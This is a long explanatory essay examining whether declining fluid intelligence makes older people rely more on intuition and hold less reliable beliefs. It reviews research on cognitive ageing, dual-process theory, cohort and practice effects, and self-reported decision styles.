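# Fluid intelligence, intuition and age: are older people's beliefs less reliable?

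## What do fluid intelligence, deliberation, intuition and reliability mean here?

Fluid intelligence is the ability to reason through new problems without relying on learned knowledge. On average it declines with age, in healthy people as well as in people with dementia. Crystallized intelligence, the knowledge and skills a person has acquired, grows or holds steady for much longer. Psychologists have studied this pattern for about a century, and it raises the question of how far to trust what older people think.

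That conclusion is sometimes used to support practical proposals. In *The Precipitous Decline in Reasoning and Other Key Abilities with Age*, Kaufman (2021) argued that falling scores on reasoning tests bear on judgement and decision-making, and proposed computerised testing for US federal judges, who in effect serve for life. More often, the idea is a background assumption in research on thinking. For instance, *Testing the Foreign Language Effect on Cognitive Reflection in Older Adults* starts from the proposal that deliberative thinking is more likely to decline with age than thinking led by feeling.

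Spelled out, the inference has four claims:

1. Fluid intelligence declines with age.
2. Older people therefore deliberate less.
3. They rely more on intuition instead.
4. Their beliefs are therefore less reliable.

Each of these claims could be true while the next is false. Fluid intelligence could decline without any drop in deliberation, because most everyday questions don't require anyone's full reasoning ability, and a person who reasons more slowly can take longer. Older people could deliberate less without relying more on intuition, because they might instead ask a daughter, look the matter up, follow a written rule, or not form an opinion. And they could rely more on intuition without losing accuracy if their intuitions are good, as a nurse's may be after forty years on the wards.

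Older people's beliefs could also be less reliable for reasons other than declining fluid intelligence. If older people hold more false beliefs about some topic, the cause might be what their schools taught in 1960. So evidence about the accuracy of their beliefs does not, by itself, show that declining fluid intelligence is the cause.

### Fluid and crystallized intelligence

The psychologist Raymond Cattell introduced the two terms in print in 1943. According to *Hebb and Cattell* (Brown, 2016), a history based on the two men's letters, Cattell took much of the idea from Donald Hebb and renamed it. Hebb had used the terms "intelligence A" and "intelligence B". John Horn, Cattell's former student, later developed the theory with him.

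In Cattell's account, fluid ability is a general ability to see relations between things, whether the things are new or familiar. Crystallized ability consists of "discriminatory habits long established in a particular field". Fluid ability builds these habits, but once they are established, using them no longer takes fresh insight. For example, a child has to work out why 7 × 8 makes 56, while an adult can simply remember it.

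A typical test item for fluid intelligence is to find the next number in the series 2, 3, 5, 8, 12. The steps grow by one each time, so the answer is 17, and people can work it out without having seen the series before. A typical item for crystallized intelligence is to define the word "tranquil", which people can't do by reasoning alone if they have never come across the word.

Tucker-Drob (2019), in *Cognitive Aging and Dementia*, distinguishes fluid tests, which require effortful processing at the time of the test, from crystallized tests, which mostly require applying what the person learned earlier. This difference is why performance on the two can change so differently through adult life.

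The division is a simplification. Even the number series requires some arithmetic. Kaufman notes that specialists now distinguish perhaps as many as twenty broad abilities, and calls a two-part model too simplistic for the details of ageing. One of those abilities is working memory, the capacity to hold information in mind while working on it. It only partly overlaps with fluid intelligence, and in Kaufman's data it declines less steeply than reasoning does. This complicates the inference, because the leading account of deliberation depends on working memory.

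### Intuition and deliberation

Dual-process theories divide thinking into intuition and deliberation. Intuition is judgement that comes to mind quickly and with little effort, whether from feeling, habit or practised recognition. Deliberation is slow, effortful thinking that depends on working memory. Many writers call intuition "System 1" and deliberation "System 2".

People have also described intuition and deliberation as unconscious and conscious, emotional and logical, or biased and correct, among other contrasts. Evans and Stanovich (2013), in *Dual-Process Theories of Higher Cognition*, think most of these contrasts often accompany the distinction but do not define it. They define deliberation by its heavy use of working memory and by the ability to think about a possibility while keeping it separate from what one believes is true. Intuition runs automatically and does not need working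 memory.

An example from *Advancing theorizing about fast-and-slow thinking* (De Neys, 2022) helps show what working memory is for. You win a prize if you draw a red marble from one of two trays. The small tray holds 10 marbles, one of them red, and the large tray holds 100, nine of them red. Many people prefer the large tray because it has more red marbles, but the small tray gives a better chance of winning, 10% against 9%. To work this out by deliberation, you have to keep four numbers in mind, turn them into two proportions, compare the proportions, and set aside the answer that came to mind first.

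In Evans and Stanovich's version of the theory, intuition supplies a default answer, which deliberation may or may not change. If deliberation requires working memory, and working memory declines with age, then older people should accept more of their default answers without checking them.

Some experiments support this picture in general, leaving age aside. When experimenters hurry people, or make them remember something else at the same time, people become worse at judging whether an argument is valid and more swayed by whether its conclusion is believable. Evans and Stanovich point out that the errors lean toward believable conclusions, whereas we would expect more random guessing if the hurry had only made the task harder.

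Evans and Stanovich argue that the accuracy of intuition depends on the environment. They call the idea that intuition is the inaccurate kind of thinking perhaps the most persistent fallacy about theories that distinguish it from deliberation. A benign environment has useful cues that the person has practised responding to and that nobody is manipulating. In a hostile environment, the useful cues are missing, or someone else has arranged them for profit, as advertisers do. The same person with the same habits may therefore judge well in a familiar workshop and badly on the phone with a fraudster.

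### De Neys's criticism

Wim De Neys, a psychologist in Paris, objects to what he calls exclusivity, the assumption that only deliberation can produce the logical answer when intuition and logic conflict.

The Cognitive Reflection Test (CRT) is a set of short problems, each of which suggests a quick wrong answer. In the best-known one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. How much does the ball cost? Ten cents comes to mind at once, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. The right answer is five cents. On the traditional view, people who answer correctly think of "ten cents" first and then correct themselves.

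To test this, researchers ask for two answers. Participants first give whatever comes to mind while facing a short deadline, having to remember something else, or both, and then see the problem again with as much time as they like. De Neys reports that people who end up with the correct answer often gave it the first time, whereas the traditional view implies that most of them should have started with the wrong one. He also cites a large study by Lawson, Larrick and Soll, in which obstacles to deliberation lowered accuracy on a range of classic problems from 62% to 52%, a loss of about one in six correct answers.

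Cognitive ability seems to matter for quick, intuitive answers too. In *The smart intuitor*, Raoelison, Thompson and De Neys found that cognitive capacity correlated at 0.44 with getting the answer right intuitively and at 0.22 with correcting a wrong first answer (0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one). Thompson (2018) reports a similar result from an experiment in which 224 people judged cases by either a stereotype or the statistics. The statistics interfered when people with high capacity tried to go by the stereotype, while the stereotype interfered when people with low capacity tried to go by the statistics. Beucler (2026) restates the resulting view that good reasoners may stand out mainly for having sound intuitions, and less for correcting bad ones.

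There are several reasons to be cautious about this. De Neys admits that no deadline can guarantee that a participant did not deliberate at all. It is also unclear what underlies the quick correct answers. *Logical intuitions or matching heuristics* compares two explanations, that people grasp logic intuitively and that they use a matching shortcut which happens to agree with logic. The philosopher Aliya Dewey separates producing an answer from choosing it. In *Categorizing Judgments as Likely to be Selected by Intuition or Deliberation*, she argues that even if intuition produces both "ten cents" and "five cents", people might settle on one only by intuition and on the other only by deliberation. She suggests dropping the strict claim and asking which answers people are more likely to choose by intuition and which by deliberation.

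De Neys accepts that people have to deliberate when a problem is entirely new and no intuition comes to mind. Fluid intelligence tests are designed to present such problems. In the two experiments of *Intuition and Deliberation in Fluid Intelligence Tests*, participants answered abstract pattern puzzles twice, first under pressure and then freely. Most of the correct final answers came from deliberate correction of the first answer, although more than 20% of the good reasoners were consistently right at the first attempt. So the criticism seems stronger for familiar kinds of problem, such as simple sums and proportions, than for the new problems that define fluid intelligence.

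If good intuitions come from years of practice, they might outlast the ability that first built them, and older people could rely on them with little loss of accuracy. But if good intuitions depend on a person's current ability, they might get worse as it declines, and an older person's accuracy could then fall even if they relied on intuition no more than before. The correlations above do not show which is right, because they compare different people rather than following the same people through a decline. In either case, whether someone gets the bat-and-ball problem right is poor evidence of whether they deliberated or relied on intuition.

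### Capacity, preference and use

Researchers and commentators often say that older people "think less analytically". This can mean that older people are less able to deliberate, like it less, or do it less.

The capacity to deliberate is how well a person can deliberate when trying hard. Tests of fluid intelligence and working memory measure it. Researchers usually measure the preference for deliberation with questionnaires, especially those on need for cognition, which is how much a person enjoys and seeks out effortful thinking. Actual use is whether the person deliberated about a particular question on a particular occasion. It is the hardest of the three to measure, because a slow answer might reflect careful thought or just slow reading, and a correct answer might have come intuitively.

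Evans and Stanovich's theory distinguishes the capacity to deliberate from the preference for doing so. Fluid intelligence reflects how well someone can deliberate once they have started. Thinking dispositions, such as the tendency to gather information before making up one's mind, affect whether they start. A very intelligent person may therefore check their thinking less than someone of modest ability does.

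The distinction matters in studies of ageing because measuring working memory alone can miss the role of need for cognition. *Belief Bias Effect in Older Adults* found that each helped to account for the difference between young and older adults when logic and belief conflicted, but only need for cognition did so when logic and belief agreed.

People can also deliberate as much as before while their capacity to do so falls. Tucker-Drob observes that everyday life does not usually require people to perform at their maximum. Someone who could once handle seven pieces of information and can now manage five is no worse off when a decision involves three. This spare capacity has limits, since cognitive tests still predict a good deal about everyday life, including how well older people manage money and medication. We therefore need separate evidence that people who are less able to deliberate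 also deliberate less, preferably from the kinds of question on which people form beliefs.

### Reliability and calibration

Here, the reliability of a way of forming or keeping beliefs is the proportion of true beliefs it produces in a given domain. If a gardener's hunches about overnight frost are right nine times in ten, that way of forming beliefs about frost is 90% reliable, but we can't infer from this how reliable the same gardener's hunches about pension funds are. Philosophers who base theories of justified belief on reliability disagree about how to distinguish one way of forming beliefs from another, but to read the experiments we only need to ask what the person was judging and how.

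Calibration is the match between how confident people are and how often they are right. Suppose Ann and Ben each answer 100 questions. Ann gets 60 right and is 60% sure of each answer. Ben gets 80 right and is certain of all of them. Ben is more reliable, but Ann is better calibrated, so she can give you more useful advice about whether to double-check her answers. Age could affect reliability without affecting calibration, or the reverse.

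The stage a belief is at also matters. Forming a belief means coming to hold it. Keeping it means continuing to hold it, often for decades and usually without thinking about it. Revising it means changing or dropping it in response to new evidence.

A woman who is 75 now might have learned in 1970, when she was 19, that stress causes stomach ulcers. Doctors have since found that a bacterium and common painkillers cause most of them. If she still believes the stress theory, declining fluid intelligence cannot be why she first accepted it, because she was too young. At most, the decline could have made her less likely to notice later that something she read contradicted the theory. She may equally have never come across the newer finding, for reasons unrelated to her reasoning ability.

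The same separation works in older people's favour. Hebb, quoted by Brown, wrote that a better response may need intellectual power to appear for the first time "but not necessarily for its persistence". He was writing about intelligence tests, but the point also applies to beliefs. A person who worked out at 35 how compound interest builds up a debt can still hold the correct belief at 80 without being able to repeat the derivation. The inference is therefore most plausible for new beliefs about unfamiliar matters and for revisions that take some working out, and least plausible for true beliefs that a person settled long ago, on subjects where the facts have not changed.

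### Comparing people of different ages

A cross-sectional study compares people of different ages at one time. Horn and Cattell tested their theory this way in 1967, comparing 297 people in five age groups between 14 and 61, according to Simply Psychology's *Fluid Intelligence vs. Crystallized Intelligence*. The weakness of this design is that the groups differ in more than age. People born in 1940 had different schooling from people born in 1990, which may affect both their test scores and their beliefs. A difference caused by when people were born, rather than by ageing, is called a cohort effect.

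A longitudinal study tests the same people repeatedly as they age, which removes that problem but creates others. People improve at tests they have taken before, and those with lower scores are more likely to drop out. Tucker-Drob concludes that cross-sectional studies tend to overstate decline and longitudinal ones tend to understate it. Most experiments on reasoning and belief compare a young group with an old one, so a cohort effect is nearly always a possible explanation for their results.

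Both designs usually report averages. Kaufman, who makes as strong a case as anyone for worrying about decline, says that the group data do not apply to any particular person, and that the only way to learn a person's abilities is to test them.

Researchers also don't agree on the age at which people become "older". Some studies start at 60 and others at 65, as *Structural Neural Correlates of Double Decision Performance in Older Adults* does. The sample in *Older adults with lower autobiographical memory abilities report less age-related decline* ranges from 50 to 93. The typical participants in two studies of "older adults" can therefore be decades apart in age, and that difference alone may explain why the studies disagree.

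## How much does fluid intelligence decline with age, and when does the decline begin?

In cross-sectional studies, older people score lower on average than younger people on tests of fluid intelligence. *Coupled Cognitive Changes in Adulthood* (Tucker-Drob, Brandmaier and Lindenberger, 2019) puts the correlation between age and test scores at roughly -0.40 to -0.60 for abstract reasoning, spatial ability, processing speed and memory for events. Squaring these correlations shows that age is associated with roughly 16% to 36% of the variation in scores. This is a strong relationship by the standards of psychology, but it leaves most of the differences between people unexplained.

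To estimate how many IQ points people lose with age, Kaufman used the Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale, a standard IQ test, to compare people aged 16 to 89 with a reference group aged 20 to 34, adjusting for education. Scores for quickly solving new problems peaked in the late twenties, held steady for a while, and then fell by about five points a decade from the mid-forties.

Researchers usually measure differences like this in standard deviations (SDs). The SD measures how widely scores spread around their average, and about two-thirds of people score within one SD of it. One SD is 15 points on the IQ scale, so five points a decade is a third of an SD, and the gap between people aged 45 and 75 is about one SD.

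This score combines reasoning with spatial ability and speed. In Kaufman's data, processing speed peaks at about age sixteen and a half, much earlier than reasoning, so people working without a time limit may lose less than five points a decade.

### Following the same generations

To limit cohort effects, Kaufman also compared the same generations across successive editions of the Wechsler test. Each edition comes with scores from a new representative sample, so the individuals differ. People born between 1926 and 1930, for example, were 67 on average in the 1995 sample and 79 in the 2007 sample.

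The four oldest groups were aged 59 to 77 in 1995, and over the next 12 years their scores for reasoning and spatial ability fell by an average of 0.52 SD, or about eight IQ points. Speed fell by 0.56 SD and working memory by 0.40 SD. Kaufman also compared samples from 1953, 1978 and 1995, using an older score that combines reasoning, spatial ability and speed. Four generations lost between 0.77 and 0.9 SD over the first 25 years, and between 1.47 and 1.53 SD over the full 42 years. The 42-year loss is a little over five IQ points a decade, close to the cross-sectional figure.

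Kaufman's results are less consistent about when the decline starts. The youngest of the four generations was about 24 in 1953 and 49 in 1978, by which time it had lost at least 0.77 SD, yet in the cross-sectional data people of 49 have barely begun to decline. The generation that went from 24 to 66 also lost as much as the one that went from 47 to 89, which is odd if decline speeds up in old age. Survival may be part of the reason, since people who reach 89 and can still sit an IQ test are probably healthier than most of their generation. The results also depend on statistical adjustments for changes in the test and in the wider culture, and an error in those adjustments would make every generation's loss look too large or too small. The total loss over adult life therefore seems better established than its timing.

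### How cohort effects, practice and drop-out distort the figures

Cohort effects usually make cross-sectional studies overstate decline. Suppose that 45-year-olds average 100 points on a test today and 75-year-olds average 85, a gap of 15 points. If today's 75-year-olds averaged 94 when they were 45, they have lost only nine points with age, and the other six come from the difference between the generations.

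Differences between generations can be very large. *Birth cohort differences in cognitive performance in 75- and 80-year-olds* (Munukka, Koivunen and colleagues, 2020) compared people aged 75 and 80 in the Finnish city of Jyväskylä in 1989–1990 with people of the same ages there in 2017–2018. One test gave them 90 seconds to match symbols to numbers. Women aged 75 averaged 21 correct matches in the earlier study and 35 in the later one, while men aged 75 averaged 22 and 33. Even the 80-year-olds of 2017–2018 did much better than the 75-year-olds of 1989–1990.

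Schooling had doubled between the two studies, from about six years to about twelve. Adjusting for education cut the difference among 75-year-old men from 10.6 symbols to 3.0. The later study had a lower participation rate, 40% against 77%, so it may have attracted fitter people, although Munukka and colleagues found no clear differences between the non-participants in the two periods. The symbol test mainly measures speed, but Munukka and colleagues cite earlier work in which cohort differences were generally larger for both speed and reasoning than for vocabulary and general knowledge. Cross-sectional studies are therefore likely to exaggerate the decline in fluid intelligence in particular.

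Practice on the tests hides some of the decline in longitudinal studies. To measure its effect, researchers can recruit new people of the same age at each follow-up and compare them with the returning participants. If the groups are otherwise alike, the returning participants' advantage comes from practice.

Elman, Buchholz and colleagues (2025), in *Practice effects persist over two decades of cognitive testing*, measured practice effects in 1,608 men who had served in the US military during the Vietnam era. The men took 30 measures about every six years, from an average age of 56 to an average age of 74. Practice raised scores on 12 measures at the first follow-up, by 0.14 to 0.34 SD, and on seven at the third, by 0.23 to 0.35 SD. The decline Kaufman found, 0.52 SD over 12 years, is about 0.26 SD over six, so practice could hide all of a six-year decline. Elman and colleagues found the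 largest effects on memory and spatial tests, so we can't assume that reasoning scores benefit as much.

*Age and cognitive decline in the UK Biobank* (Cornelis, Wang and colleagues, 2019) used data from a health study of about half a million British volunteers. It estimated that practice inflated reasoning scores by up to about 10%, and more for older people. Researchers often estimate the effect of ageing by comparing how fast older and younger participants change. If older participants gain more from practice, this comparison makes ageing look less harmful than it is.

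Drop-out also tends to make decline look smaller. Suppose 100 people average 100 points at age 70, and 60 of them return at 80. If those 60 averaged 105 at 70 and 98 at 80, they lost seven points, but comparing the averages of everyone tested at each age shows a loss of only two. Researchers can avoid this mistake by comparing each returning person with their own earlier score. But they can't observe the later scores of the people who left, so they will still underestimate the average decline if those people were declining faster.

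It is unclear how often people who start with low scores decline faster. Cornelis and colleagues found that speed and visual memory declined faster in such people, but they note that smaller studies found similar rates of decline at all starting levels. Tucker-Drob, Brandmaier and Lindenberger see little consistent evidence that a person's starting level predicts their rate of change. Illness could still cause people both to decline and to drop out of studies, whatever their starting level.

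Kaufman's comparisons of generations avoid the practice problem, because new people take each edition. They also limit cohort effects, but they depend on the adjustments described above. According to Tucker-Drob and colleagues, cross-sectional and longitudinal estimates differ substantially less once researchers allow for cohort effects, practice and drop-out. Longitudinal studies show a shallower decline in earlier adulthood and are closer to the cross-sectional figures later in life. So five points a decade is probably about right for people in their late sixties and seventies, but too steep for people in their forties and fifties.

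### Why reasoning scores in UK Biobank rose until 60

One of the largest data sets appears to contradict all this. About 159,000 UK Biobank participants without neurological disease had two minutes to answer 13 questions in a test labelled "fluid intelligence". Those under 45 averaged 6.02 correct answers, compared with 6.22 for people aged 55 to 59, 6.04 for those aged 60 to 64, and 5.65 for those 65 and over. The drop between the last two groups is only about a sixth of an SD.

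The most likely explanation is that the test partly measures knowledge. For example, one question requires knowing the opposite of "relaxed". *Cerebral cortical structures linked to intelligence* reports a correlation of only -0.026 between age and scores on this test, which it describes as a test of verbal and numerical reasoning that reflects both fluid and crystallized ability. Another UK Biobank test, in which people match symbols to numbers, depends much less on knowledge. The average score on that test was 23.4 among the under-45s and 16.1 among the over-65s, a difference of about 1.5 SD.

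The volunteers were also unusual, since only 5.4% of the people invited took part. If the older volunteers were especially healthy for their age, the age differences would be larger in the whole population than in the sample. The UK Biobank scores are therefore weak evidence that fluid intelligence stays stable until 60, but better evidence that people can keep doing well at problems that combine reasoning with familiar words and numbers.

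Cornelis and colleagues report that age differences in reaction time were ten to twelve times as large in the cross-sectional analysis as in the longitudinal one, and suggest that cohort effects may be responsible. But the ratio seems to compare a total difference with a yearly rate. In the cross-sectional analysis, people over 65 were 91 milliseconds slower than people under 45. In the longitudinal analysis, the older group slowed by 7.5 milliseconds a year more than the younger group. At that rate, the 91-millisecond gap would develop in about twelve years, so this comparison is not good evidence that cohort effects explain most of the difference.

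### Skills that people keep using

The most encouraging recent evidence comes from *Age and cognitive skills*, a 2025 paper by the economists Hanushek, Kinne and colleagues. It uses an international survey that tests how well adults aged 16 to 65 handle written texts (literacy) and numbers (numeracy). Cross-sectional results from 25 countries, which compare people of different ages, show average scores falling from around age 30. In Germany, however, the survey retested 3,263 of the original 5,379 people about three and a half years later.

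Hanushek and colleagues calculated the average change at each age and joined these changes into a single curve. Average literacy rose until 46 and then fell slightly. Numeracy peaked at 41 and fell more steeply, but at 65 it was still at least as high as in the early twenties.

They corrected each person's change for reversion to the mean. Someone who scores very high on one occasion has probably had some luck, such as easy questions or a good day, and will tend to score lower next time without having lost any skill. Someone who scores very low will tend to improve. The correction is:

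corrected change = (second score − first score) + (1 − *r*) × (first score − average first score)

*r* is the correlation between people's first and second scores. Suppose *r* is 0.8, and a woman scores 1 SD above average the first time and 0.85 SD above average the second time. Her raw change is -0.15 SD. The correction adds 0.2 SD (0.2 × 1), which turns the apparent loss into a gain of 0.05 SD.

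The result that attracted most attention concerns the 2,497 participants with jobs, whom the survey had asked how often they did things like reading manuals, calculating budgets and using fractions, at work and at home. Among people who used a skill more than the median, average scores rose into their fifties and then levelled off, with no decline up to age 65. Among people who used it less than the median, scores began to decline in the mid-thirties. Office workers and graduates continued to improve after 40 only if they also used the skill often.

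As Hanushek and colleagues acknowledge, the study didn't randomly assign people to use their skills more or less. People may read and calculate a great deal because their skills are holding up well, or because they are healthy and have demanding jobs. Measuring use before the change in skills helps a little, since a later decline can't have affected what people reported earlier. Adjusting for occupation, education and sex roughly halved the association between use and change in literacy, and reduced the association for numeracy by about a quarter.

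The correction itself is another reason for caution. Without it, frequent users appeared to lose numeracy after 40, and infrequent users declined much less than they did with it. Hanushek and colleagues take this to show how much the correction matters. But they grouped people by use, not by test score, and in a large group lucky and unlucky scores should roughly cancel out. If frequent users' true average stayed 0.3 SD above everyone else's, they would score about 0.3 SD above average on both tests, and their raw change would correctly be zero. With *r* at 0.8, the correction would credit them with a gain of 0.06 SD between tests. Over the 25 years from 40 to 65, this would add up to about 0.4 SD of improvement that never happened, and infrequent users would show a similar false loss.

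The correction would be more appropriate if whatever temporarily raised people's first scores also led them to report more use. The published data don't show whether it did. The peaks at 46 and 41 seem more reliable, because another version of the correction, which kept differences between ages separate, gave nearly identical results. Practice could still have moved the peaks somewhat later. Hanushek and colleagues think this very unlikely, since most participants got different questions the second time and nobody learned their first score. But the average raw gains were only 0.049 SD in literacy and 0.020 SD in numeracy, so even a slight benefit from practice would matter.

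The study stops at 65, so it provides little evidence about the people for whom decline matters most. Literacy and numeracy are also not pure measures of fluid intelligence, because people learn both at school. Hanushek and colleagues say it is unclear in advance whether such skills should decline early, like fluid abilities, or late, like crystallized ones. A 60-year-old accountant may therefore be as good as ever with budgets while getting slower at unfamiliar puzzles.

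### When does the decline begin?

Two newer longitudinal studies have different results, largely because of what they measured and how. *Nonlinear Lifespan Trajectories of Memory and Fluid Reasoning* (Argiris, Stern and Habeck, 2025) used tests much closer to pure fluid reasoning. Participants completed visual patterns, found the set of letters that broke a rule, and worked out where the holes would be in a sheet of paper that had been folded, punched and unfolded. The 441 adults were aged 20 to over 80, and some were followed for up to 12 years.

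Older participants did clearly worse than younger ones, but individuals showed no statistically significant change over time. Their reasoning may still have declined. The 441 participants had only about 700 scans in total, so many came just once. Those who returned did the same tasks each time, with a training session beforehand, so practice may have hidden some decline. There was also weak evidence, short of statistical significance, that change over time depended on age.

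*Timing of cognitive decline onset and life-course trajectories* (Novotný, Klil-Drori and colleagues, 2026) combined studies from China, the United States and the Czech Republic, with 14,389 adults tested twice, about eight years apart. Average scores fell even among people aged 31 to 40, by 1.2 points on a scale of 0 to 100, and the decline became much steeper after 60. Attention, language and other abilities apart from memory began to decline in the early thirties, while memory did not clearly decline until after 50.

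Novotný and colleagues define the onset of decline as the youngest age group with a statistically significant drop, so the age they report depends partly on sample size, because a larger sample can detect a smaller drop. When they analysed the three studies separately, the drop in total scores appeared later in China and the Czech Republic than in the combined data. The tests were brief checks of general mental function, some done by telephone, and were not designed to measure fluid intelligence. A loss of 1.2 points out of 100 is also unlikely to affect anyone's daily life, as Novotný and colleagues say.

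Abilities that matter for deliberation can also decline at different rates. In *Different measures of working memory decline at different rates across adult ageing*, Forsberg, Belletier and colleagues (2025) asked 539 people aged 15 to 90 to remember a string of letters, to judge whether a bar would fit through a gap, and then to do both at once. Performance on the bar task fell steadily with age, and faster than memory did. But the additional drop in performance from doing both tasks at once did not seem to grow after age 35. The study was cross-sectional and most participants volunteered online, so people in their eighties who struggle with computers were probably missing. Even so, it suggests that older people may find each part of a problem harder without having more trouble combining the parts.

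Fluid intelligence does not start to decline at a single age. Speed seems to decline first, perhaps from early adulthood. Average reasoning ability may start to fall in the thirties or forties, but the losses are small enough that whether they appear at all depends on the method used. Results are more consistent after about 60 or 65, when both cross-sectional and longitudinal studies generally show a substantial decline.

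### Does education slow the decline?

More educated people score higher at every age. Kaufman reports that Wechsler test scores decline at essentially the same rate at all levels of education, though other researchers have concluded that education slows the decline.

The largest recent study mostly supports Kaufman's view. In *Reevaluating the Role of Education in Cognitive Decline and Brain Aging*, Fjell, Rogeberg and colleagues (2025) analysed memory tests from 170,795 people over 50 in 33 Western countries. People with more education remembered more words from a list at every age, but their scores fell at almost the same rate as those of people with less education. In a smaller set of studies with brain scans, the more educated half started about 0.33 SD higher and lost 0.20 SD over ten years, while the less educated half lost 0.26 SD. The brain regions most closely tied to memory also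 shrank at nearly the same rate in both groups.

Fjell and colleagues think much of the difference in level between more and less educated people existed early in life, partly because children who do well on cognitive tests tend to stay in education for longer. Their study measured memory, so it does not directly show how reasoning changes. The head start can still matter, because if the more educated half kept losing 0.20 SD a decade, they would take more than sixteen years to fall to the level at which the other half began.

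This difference between level and rate helps explain some of the disagreement. *Association between education level and cognitive trajectories from midlife to late life* found that people with at least a high school education had far lower odds of a "persistently low" path than people who could not read (odds ratio 0.03). It describes this as protection against decline. But people who start with low scores and decline at the ordinary rate will also have persistently low scores, so the result mostly concerns level. Nichols, Gross and colleagues (2025), in *Associations Between Education and Cognitive Decline Revisited*, summarise the wider evidence as showing that more education is associated with higher scores, while most research finds no association with the rate of decline. They add that most of this evidence comes from rich countries.

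Hanushek and colleagues' results seem to suggest the opposite, since German graduates' skills kept rising in middle age while other workers' skills fell. Part of the explanation may be that graduates keep practising literacy and numeracy at work, whereas few people practise memorising word lists. But graduates also score above average, so correcting for reversion to the mean could have exaggerated their gains, as it could have for frequent users. The evidence that education slows the decline of fluid intelligence itself is weak.

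### How much do older and younger people overlap?

An average difference of one SD between younger and older people is large, but it leaves a good deal of overlap between the two groups. Kaufman's cross-sectional figures imply roughly this difference, with an average of 100 points at age 45 and 85 at age 75. This example assumes that scores in both groups follow a bell curve with an SD of 15.

The younger group's average score of 100 is one SD above the older group's average. On a bell curve, about 16% of people score at least one SD above average, so roughly one in six of the older group reasons better than the average younger person.

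If we pick one person at random from each group, the older person scores 15 points lower on average. Because both scores vary, the difference between them has an SD of √(15² + 15²), or about 21 points. The older person scores higher when the difference is more than 15 points (about 0.71 SD) more favourable to them than average, which happens about 24% of the time.

Scores may vary more in the older group than in the younger one. Tucker-Drob and colleagues stress that some people decline steeply while others keep a high level of ability, and Novotný and colleagues found that some improved. If people decline at different rates, and their rate has little to do with where they started, scores will spread out as a group ages. If the older group's SD were 18, about 20% of older people would score above the younger average, and a random older person would outscore a random younger one 26% of the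 time.

If you knew only that one person was 45 and another 75, and guessed that the younger one had higher fluid intelligence, you would be right about three times in four. For people aged 60 and 75, whose average scores differ by about half an SD if scores fall five points a decade, the same guess would be right about 64% of the time.

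## Do older people rely more on intuition than younger people do?

Psychologists had reasons to expect a shift towards intuition before they had much evidence of one. Peters, Hess, Västfjäll and Auman set out these reasons in *Adult Age Differences in Dual Information Processes* (2007), a review that later researchers often start from. In their model, deliberation becomes less efficient with age, which by itself should make decisions worse. But older people also adapt by becoming more selective about when to deliberate and paying more attention to emotional goals, and they have more experience to draw on. Depending on the situation, these changes could make their decisions better or worse.

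Delaney, Strough and colleagues (2015) explain in *Variations in Decision-Making Profiles by Age and Gender* why people might rely more on intuition as they age. The fluid abilities and working memory that support deliberation decline, while the emotional skills that support intuition may hold steady or even improve, so older people might compensate by going with quick gut reactions.

This argument infers how much older people use deliberate reasoning mostly from how well they can do it. Suppose a man of 75 has to choose between two phone contracts. At 45 he could have compared them in ten minutes, but now it takes him twenty. He might give up and pick the one that feels right, or he might spend the twenty minutes, which he can probably spare now that he has retired. To conclude from the decline in fluid intelligence that older people rely more on intuition, we have to assume that the extra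 ten minutes usually put people off.

Under the model, however, older people could still deliberate as much as anyone about a large decision if they save their deliberation for what matters to them. Peters and colleagues themselves called the evidence on age differences in decision-making sparse and noted contradictions and gaps in the literature.

The idea has lasted anyway. Bjälkebring and Peters later restated it, arguing that older people compensate for weaker deliberation by deliberating selectively, drawing on experience and processing emotions differently. *Emotion, Aging, and Decision Making*, a short 2023 review, still describes older adults as relying on intact feelings in place of declining deliberation. It advises letting them consult their feelings about the options while protecting them from moods unrelated to the decision.

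*Information use in risky decision making* tested the model fairly directly by comparing a "hot" version of a gambling task, which is supposed to engage the emotions, with a "cold" version, which is supposed to require deliberation. If ageing weakens deliberation and spares feeling, age should make more difference in the cold version. The experiment found no significant sign of this in how much risk people took. Older adults used less of the available information in both versions, which looks more like a general change in how they handled the task than a shift from deliberation to feeling. However, a non-significant result can't rule out a small shift, and gambling is only one kind of decision.

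### How older people describe their own decisions

The simplest way to look for a shift is to ask people how they decide. Delaney and colleagues surveyed 1,075 members of an American internet panel, aged 18 to 93, with a 25-item questionnaire about important decisions. It covers five styles:

- rational ("My decision making requires careful thought")
- intuitive ("When making decisions, I rely upon my instincts")
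- spontaneous ("I make quick decisions")
- dependent, which means consulting other people
- avoidant, which means putting decisions off

They then used a statistical method that groups people with similar answers, and it produced three profiles. People with the first profile scored high on the spontaneous style and moderately high on the intuitive one. If the model is right, this profile should become more common with age. People with the second profile relied heavily on others, and people with the third profile scored low on every style, especially the spontaneous and dependent ones.

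The odds of having the intuitive, spontaneous profile were about 2% lower with each additional year of age, after adjusting for sex, education, income, ethnicity and marital status. Over 40 years this compounds, so a 70-year-old has about 45% of a 30-year-old's odds (0.98⁴⁰ ≈ 0.45). That estimate is quite uncertain, because the 95% confidence interval for the yearly odds ratio runs from 0.973 to 0.992, which over 40 years gives anything from 33% to 73%.

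Odds differ from probabilities. If 40% of 30-year-olds had this profile, their odds would be 40 to 60, or 0.67. The odds for 70-year-olds would be about 0.30, which means that 23% of them would have it. That is a noticeable difference between groups, but age is a weak guide to whether an individual has the profile. Age and all the other characteristics together accounted for only about 4% of the variation in who had it.

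The profile mostly measures speed. The three groups differed far more in the spontaneous style than in the intuitive style, so the result is better evidence that older people report fewer snap decisions than that they trust their instincts less. The groups hardly differed in the rational style because most people claimed it, with an average rating of 4.17 out of 5.

People who rated themselves as more rational also rated themselves as slightly more intuitive, with a correlation of 0.16. This fits poorly with the idea of a shift, which assumes that more intuition means less deliberation. People apparently see themselves as doing both, and they may be right. For example, someone buying a house can check the survey, the mortgage and the bus routes, then choose between the last two houses by feel.

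Delaney and colleagues cite two other surveys, which found opposite age differences in intuition. Loo, in 2000, found that older students described themselves as less intuitive than younger ones did, but the students were aged 19 to 50, so the study didn't cover old age. Bruine de Bruin, Parker and Fischhoff, in 2007, surveyed adults in the community and found that older people described themselves as both more rational and more intuitive. If both scores rise, neither style is replacing the other. Older respondents may also simply have agreed more readily with the questionnaire's statements.

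*Age and gender differences in preferences for rational and experiential thinking* (Sladek, Bond and Phillips, 2010) combined five studies with a total of 520 adults aged 20 to 74. The questionnaire measured need for cognition and "faith in intuition" separately. The two preferences seemed to converge during adulthood and then diverge later. But the average age was 41, with an SD of about 12. If the ages roughly followed a bell curve, only about a dozen participants were over 65, so the evidence for the later divergence comes from very few people.

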